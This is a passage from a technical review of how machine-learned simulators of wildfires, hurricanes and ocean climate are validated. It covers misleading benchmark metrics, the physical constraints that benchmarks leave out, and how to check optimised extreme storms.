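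Independent simulators are another remedy. Risser and colleagues fitted an extreme value distribution to the physics-based ensemble and compared the fit with the huge ensemble. On 30% of the world's land, the huge ensemble's extreme heat lay outside the range the fit allowed. This disagreement shows where an estimate of worst-case heat depends on the choice of model, but not which model is better. The huge ensemble receives no information about the land surface, which Zhang's results suggest is a serious omission, while the physics-based ensemble is small and needs extrapolation.

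The two ensembles are also not fully independent. The machine-learned models trained on ERA5, which comes from the same centre as the physics-based ensemble and relies on its modelling system. Shared origins make agreement look more reassuring than it is. Suppose two simulators have errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$, and neither is biased on average. The difference between them and the error of their average then have standard deviations

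$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}\quad\text{and}\quad\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}.$$

If their errors are independent, the two simulators typically differ by $1.41\sigma$ and their average is off by $0.71\sigma$. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the simulators typically differ by only $0.63\sigma$, but their average is off by $0.95\sigma$.

A planner should see the spread between simulators, because a single simulator's confidence interval leaves it out. Thompson and colleagues recommend repeating their analysis with other climate models, and Ribeiro and colleagues propose combining several climate ensembles with several fire models. If three simulators put the yearly chance of a million-acre fire at 0.3%, 1% and 2%, reporting all three is more honest than reporting only the 1%, with a margin of 0.1 percentage points, from the simulator with the most simulated years. The true figure may still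 lie outside the range. If all three simulators left out fire in the treetops, for example, their estimates of how often the largest forest fires occur could be close together and all too low.

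## Physical and practical constraints that benchmarks leave out

A domain constraint is a physical, geographical or operational fact that every acceptable synthetic event must satisfy, such as the rule that water does not burn. Checking these constraints requires no historical record or simulator, so they apply even to events larger than any on record, for which the other tests have little data to compare. Common benchmarks rarely check them, so a model can score very well while generating events that violate them.

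### Kinds of constraint

| Kind | Example of a violation | How firm the rule is |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation laws and physical relations | A river carries away more water than rain and storage supplied | Exact, apart from measurement error |
| Geography | A fire burns bare rock | Firm for fuel, looser for barriers, because embers cross rivers and roads |
| Memory between events | The same forest burns at full intensity two summers in a row | A tendency that fades as fuel grows back |
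| Operations | Thirty simultaneous fires each get the usual number of crews | Depends on budgets and decisions |

Some developers build conservation laws into training. Gu and colleagues describe a flood generator whose training loss includes penalties for violating the balance of mass and energy. For a river basin, the mass balance is

$$\text{rain}=\text{river flow}+\text{evaporation}+\text{change in stored water}.$$

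A penalty discourages violations but does not rule them out, so evaluators still have to measure them in the output. Gu and colleagues describe an evaluation that used t-tests, which compare averages, and plots of the data's overall structure, but neither would reveal a generated flood with more water than is physically possible.

The effect of past fires on later ones is easy to leave out because many models draw each fire separately. FireGen does this, and Hineman and colleagues list feedback between fires and the landscape as future work. A validator can measure the omission by comparing how much of the burned area falls on recently burned land in the simulation and in the real record. If 1.2% of a region burns each year, a model that ignores past fires puts about 6% of each year's burned area on land that burned in the previous five years. A much lower share in the real record would show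 that the model is missing this constraint.

Operational constraints often concern timing. An evacuation planner has to treat two fires with the same final outline differently if one reaches the town in three hours and the other in three days. FireGen gives each fire a month, a place and an ellipse, but not how it spreads hour by hour, so it cannot support evacuation planning however accurate its burned areas are.

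### Two metrics that disagree about a fire

The FARSITE-trained network described earlier does predict a fire's course, in steps of four hours. *Probabilistic Wildfire Spread Prediction Using an Autoregressive Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* compares it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then expands it into a predicted map. One test used a FARSITE fire from a place and month outside the training data. After 12 simulated hours, two common metrics ranked the networks in opposite orders:

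| Metric | Adversarial network | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.0876 | 0.3809 |
| Structural similarity (higher is better) | 0.8335 | 0.8658 |

The autoencoder had predicted almost no fire. Structural similarity compares two images $x$ and $y$ in small windows, using their means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$:

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

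The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero and make the score exactly 1 wherever both maps are blank. A blank prediction's score is therefore about equal to the unburned share of the map, or 0.87 for a fire that covers 13% of it.

The paper attributes the autoencoder's high score to its near-zero predictions, but also reports that the score covers only the area that burned in either map. A nearly blank prediction should score close to zero there, so the average probably included some of the blank background.

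Squared error gave the sensible ranking here, but it can fail when the outcome is random. Suppose a fire will burn either the northern or the southern half of a valley, with equal probability. A forecast of 0.5 everywhere has a squared error of 0.25. A generative model that draws one of the two fires at random is exactly right half the time and wrong everywhere the other half, for an average error of 0.5. Squared error therefore ranks the uniform forecast, which matches neither possible fire, above a model that produces only realistic ones.

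The adversarial network's score has a related limitation. At each step, the developers averaged five generated maps and used the average as input for the next. The score therefore measures an averaged map and provides little evidence about whether any single generated fire is possible.

### Fréchet inception distance

Developers of image generators often use the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which compares two sets of images rather than matched pairs. A network trained to classify everyday photographs turns every image into a list of numbers, called features. The FID then compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the features in the reference set ($r$) and the generated set ($g$):

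$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A low value means that the two sets look alike in typical texture, shape and variety.

In *A probabilistic approach to wildfire spread prediction using a denoising diffusion surrogate*, Yu, Ghosh and colleagues used the FID to test a diffusion model of fire spread. They trained it on data from a simulator that spreads fire from cell to cell on a grid, using vegetation and terrain from the areas of two Californian fires. The diffusion model had an FID of 49.0, compared with 165.9 for a network of the same design trained to predict a single outcome. Its squared error was also lower, at 0.0067 compared with 0.0218.

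The FID gap probably comes largely from blur, since a single best guess averages over possible fires and looks unlike any of them. The threefold gap in squared error is more surprising. With enough data and training, a regression network should come close to predicting the average outcome, which minimizes expected squared error. The baseline may therefore have been poorly trained.

The FID barely changes when a model fails to produce extreme fires. Suppose one feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the largest fire in every thousand has a value of 5. Leaving out those fires changes the distance in that feature by less than 0.0002. The FID also doesn't measure whether each fire matches its landscape, so it would stay the same if the generated maps were shuffled and paired with the wrong starting conditions.

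In the simulator, some cells are unburnable, and a burned cell never becomes unburned. The FID does not check either constraint. A validator could count how often the diffusion model burns an unburnable cell and how often a burned cell becomes unburned within one fire. Both counts should be zero, and neither requires a real fire for comparison.

A perfect match would show only that the model reproduces the simulator, which Yu and colleagues ran with a constant wind of 5 metres per second. They list average winds of about 10.5 and 8.3 metres per second (23.6 and 18.5 miles per hour) for the two real fires. They varied the strength of the wind's effect, which may partly make up for the difference. But a constant wind cannot represent a sudden shift in direction, which can turn the long side of a fire into its front.

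### Cyclones in the right place with winds too weak

The benchmark by Chalumeau and colleagues scored several properties of forecast cyclones separately, so it shows that forecasts can do well on one and poorly on another. It covers 125 storms from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025, all of which reached hurricane strength. The AI ensembles were GenCast and FGN, both from Google DeepMind, and FourCastNet 3, a successor to the model that failed the severity holdout described earlier.

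The evaluation scored tracks by turning each ensemble's predicted positions into a smooth probability map and taking the logarithm of its density at the storm's observed position. FGN beat the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. Another 12 storms were excluded because too few forecasts contained a recognisable cyclone that matched the real one. Excluding them probably did not create FGN's advantage, since 79% of its forecasts contained the storm, compared with 66% for the physics-based ensemble.

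FGN nevertheless underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, as did GenCast. The physics-based ensemble's average error in peak wind stayed below 10%. A model can therefore be the best at predicting a storm's track but still predict its damage poorly.

Restricting the score to the storm's surroundings did not solve the problem. In the 2021–2023 comparison, GenCast's CRPS around the cyclones was 3–5% lower than FourCastNet 3's for lead times of one to nine days, but GenCast underestimated peak winds more than FourCastNet 3 did over roughly the first six days. The local CRPS averages seven weather variables over every grid point in a box around the track. A box 20 degrees on each side has about 6,400 grid points, and only a few dozen lie in the storm's violent core, so errors there hardly affect the average.

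ERA5, the reference dataset, underestimates cyclone winds, so a model that matches it perfectly produces winds that are too weak, and a forecast that exceeds it may be right. Chalumeau and colleagues therefore compared the 2025 forecasts with the European Centre's operational analyses, which have stronger winds. GenCast and FGN had received further training on those analyses, yet their winds and pressures stayed closer to those of ERA5 than to those of the analyses. This may be a lasting effect of their original training on ERA5, but the benchmark did not isolate the cause.

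Chalumeau and colleagues also tested whether the models reproduce the tendency of stronger cyclones to have lower central pressure. For each forecast, they paired the strongest wind with the lowest pressure and calculated the rank correlation. It was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the operational analyses. FGN's result is notable because its training scored each variable separately and never rewarded a correct relation between wind and pressure.

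However, rank correlation does not depend on magnitude, so a model that halved every wind speed would get the same result. The test therefore shows that the models order storms consistently, but the wind at a given pressure can still be wrong. A stricter constraint would compare that wind directly. The benchmark also includes only storms that occurred, so it cannot show how often the models produce cyclones that never form.

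### Lower error, worse response

Standard metrics can also mislead about how a model performs under changed conditions. Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, trained emulators on the pre-industrial ocean simulated by the climate model CESM2. They then gave the emulators the winds, heat and sunlight of the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, when differences in Earth's orbit changed the seasons. CESM2 had simulated that period too, so the correct response was known. Almost all of the temperatures and salinities lay within the range of the training data, so the test did not require extrapolation to unfamiliar values.

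They saved versions of each emulator at several stages of training. For each version, they measured the error on withheld data from the climate it had trained on and the response skill, which is the correlation between its pattern of ocean temperature change and CESM2's. The rank correlation between error and skill was positive for all four emulators in the Pacific, between roughly 0.1 and 0.9, and ranged from −0.5 to 0.7 in the Atlantic. It would be strongly negative if low error were a good guide to skill.

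Late in training, response skill in the Atlantic fell to roughly zero for both emulators trained on the pre-industrial climate. A developer who kept the version with the lowest error, as is common, could easily have chosen a bad one. Subel and Zanna caution against reading much into the individual correlations, because versions from one training run are not independent. They also used the mid-Holocene results to identify the late decline, so choosing earlier versions probably inflated the reported skill somewhat.

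Their comparison with simpler models is just as useful. It shows that reproducing an index of El Niño is weak evidence that the emulators learned ocean dynamics. The emulators did so with a correlation above 0.98, but a linear regression that used only the local surface conditions, with no memory of the ocean's state, reached 0.90. A network with no memory also reproduced the index. Neither memoryless model captured how the seasonal cycle changed below the surface, so that test is much better evidence of learned dynamics. Wildfire validators could also run each check on a deliberately memoryless model. If that model passes, the check cannot detect lost memory, such as the missing soil moisture in ACE2.

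### What constraints cannot establish

A constraint separates possible events from impossible ones, but it provides no probabilities. Let $C$ be the set of events that satisfy every constraint. If a modeller discards all other events and draws replacements, the probability of any remaining event $A$ becomes

$$P(A\mid C)=\frac{P(A)}{P(C)}.$$

If 5% of the synthetic events are impossible, discarding them raises the probability of every remaining event by the same proportion, about 5%. This filtering therefore cannot correct a model that makes possible events too common.

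The number of violations before any correction is useful evidence. If none of 3,000 independent synthetic fires breaks a rule, the violation rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. But violations can be concentrated among the largest fires, and such a sample contains few of them. A validator should check the largest events separately, and check more of them than a random sample would contain.

A wrong constraint is worse than none because it removes real extremes. Hineman and colleagues considered adding land cover to FireGen but found that wildfires sometimes burn in seasonally wet areas. A rule forbidding fire wherever a map shows water would have excluded those fires. Similarly, an analyst at the end of 2017 might have capped Californian fires at 1.5 times the record, or about 423,000 acres, which would have ruled out the August Complex.

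Some constraints arise for technical reasons and are easy to overlook. The FARSITE-trained network was restricted to fires that stayed within its study area, a square 8 kilometres wide. This removed 40% of the 21,000 simulations, probably including most of the fastest fires.

### FireGen's rule that fires stay in their region

FireGen caps each fire's size at the area of its region and crops any part of the fire's ellipse that falls outside the region. Hineman and colleagues added the cap because the lognormal distribution sometimes produced unrealistically large fires. They call these restrictions ecologically reasonable and necessary for realistic large fires.

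Some upper limit is reasonable, since a fire cannot burn more land than it can reach. But the boundaries separate areas with different fire histories and do not stop fires. Some are just edges of the study's rectangle, such as the one along the Oregon border. The Dixie fire of 2021 started in the Sierra Nevada and burned into the southern Cascades. FireGen treats these as separate regions, so the rule makes such a fire impossible.

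The limit on size may seldom matter, because the ten regions average somewhat less than four million acres, but cropping affects fires of every size. Suppose a region is a square of 3.5 million acres and a circular fire is equally likely to be centred anywhere in it. If the square has side $L$ and the fire has radius $r$, the average share of the fire lost to cropping is about $0.85\,r/L$, slightly less for large fires:

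| Intended fire size (acres) | Average share lost |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5% |
| 100,000 | 8% |
| 500,000 | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | 24% |

The loss grows with fire size, so the rule lightens the tail of the fire-size distribution. The irregular shapes of real regions and FireGen's elongated ellipses would both tend to increase the loss. FireGen does not assign the missing land to the neighbouring region. If its annual totals use the cropped fires, the cropping is another reason to expect it to underestimate the chance that more than 685,000 acres burn in a year.

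FireGen's published checks are unlikely to reveal the problem, because Hineman and colleagues appear to have cropped the observed fires in the same way before comparing burned areas. This would remove the same kind of land from both the generated and the observed fires.

A better test of any constraint is to apply it to every uncropped fire on record. One real violation is enough to reject a rule meant to be absolute, but finding none does not prove that the rule always holds. If none of FireGen's 661 recorded fires violated a rule, up to one fire in 220 could still do so at the 95% confidence level. At the historical rate of fires, that is up to about one violation every 13 years, and the fire involved could well be the largest.

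### Judging one unprecedented storm

Constraints are most valuable when there is only one event to judge, which rules out statistical comparison. Hakim and Agrawal (2026) created such events in *Gray Swan Factory*. They started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north across the Atlantic to Canada in September 2022, and looked for small changes to the weather two days earlier that would have sent it into the US East Coast, as happened with Hurricane Sandy in 2012.

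Their method relies on NeuralGCM, the partly physical emulator, because software can calculate how each change to its starting state affects the forecast. An optimiser adjusted the starting state 1,000 times to lower the pressure near where Sandy came ashore. Separate penalties discouraged large changes to the starting temperatures and changes that caused abrupt adjustments in the first hour, a sign of unphysical noise. The resulting storm turned sharply west and reached 919 hPa, much deeper than Sandy's 940 hPa.

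The size of the change is the natural place to start, since a large enough change could produce almost anything. The storm's strength depended heavily on how much the optimiser had to pay for it:

| Penalty on changes to the starting state | Lowest pressure (hPa) |
|---|---|
| None | 896 |
| Standard | 919 |
| 5 times standard | 940 |
| 10 times standard | 950 |
| Unaltered starting state | 976 |

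Hakim and Agrawal acknowledge that the choice of penalty is arbitrary. A less arbitrary limit would be the uncertainty in the observed weather. An altered state that fits that day's observations about as well as the original does could have been the true starting point. If it does not fit that well, the storm it produces could still be possible, but it would no longer be a version of Fiona.

The storm must also be physically coherent. It strengthened because it merged with a trough, a southward dip in the jet stream, and Sandy also interacted with a trough. The air in this storm's trough reached −22 °C at a height of about 5.5 kilometres. That is slightly colder than the minimums of −21 °C and −20 °C that weather balloons at two stations in Virginia had recorded for the same date and hour since the early 1960s. This is only a weak objection to the storm, because a new year has about a 1.6%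 chance of breaking a 63-year record at one station in a stable climate, and the coldest point in a trough will usually be colder than the air above a fixed station.

Hakim and Agrawal then ran the altered starting state in two finer versions of NeuralGCM. The storm reached 927 and 929 hPa and was within one coarse grid cell of its original position. Each version has its own separately trained component, so this is evidence that the storm does not depend on one network's quirks. But the versions share a design and learned from the same reanalysis, so they may share errors. None of them resolves a hurricane's core well, and Hakim and Agrawal leave a test in a high-resolution traditional model to future work.

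Experts may notice a physical process that these calculations miss because no model includes it. But they can also reject an event merely because it is unfamiliar. One safeguard is to show them real and synthetic events without labels and ask them to name the physical process that makes an event impossible. Others can then check a specific answer, such as a wind too strong for the pressure difference.

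### An optimiser that exploits model errors

A more basic objection to manufactured events is that the optimiser may exploit a flaw in the model instead of real physics, since it searches for whatever produces the deepest storm. Hakim and Agrawal applied the same settings to four more Atlantic hurricanes, and every one became deeper than Sandy. They suggest that Sandy-like outcomes may lie close to many ordinary storms, but an optimiser that had found a reliable flaw would also succeed every time.

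A simple model shows how selection inflates extremes. Suppose the apparent strength of a storm is the sum of its true strength and an independent model error, both normally distributed with variances $\sigma_t^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. If someone selects a storm whose apparent strength is $m$ above average, its true strength is on average only

$$m\,\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

above average. If the two variances are equal, half of the excess is false. Gradient-based optimisation is not the same as choosing among random storms, but it has the same tendency to favour errors that strengthen the result.

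Rerunning the storm in another model helps because the storm was not optimised against that model's errors. The manufactured version of Fiona was 57 hPa deeper than the original forecast when run in the coarse model, and 47 hPa deeper than that same forecast when run in the finest version. On this rough measure, about a sixth of the deepening did not carry over. A fairer test would compare each run with the same version's forecast from the unaltered starting state. Even then, the rerun would reveal only errors that the versions do not share, so a traditional model would be a much stronger test.

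None of these checks show how likely the storm is. Hakim and Agrawal also ran 1,000 forecasts starting from random temperature changes of similar size, and none came close to the manufactured storm. That puts the chance of such an outcome below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, but only for Fiona's starting conditions and that kind of random change. Estimating a yearly probability would also require knowing how often suitable hurricanes and troughs occur.

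The same approach could work for a single synthetic fire. A validator could compare the wind and fuel moisture the fire requires with local records, check that its path follows burnable land, and rerun it from the same ignition in a simulator that wasn't used to generate it. An evacuation planner could reasonably base a drill on a fire that passed these checks, but an insurer setting a price would still need to know how often to expect such a fire.
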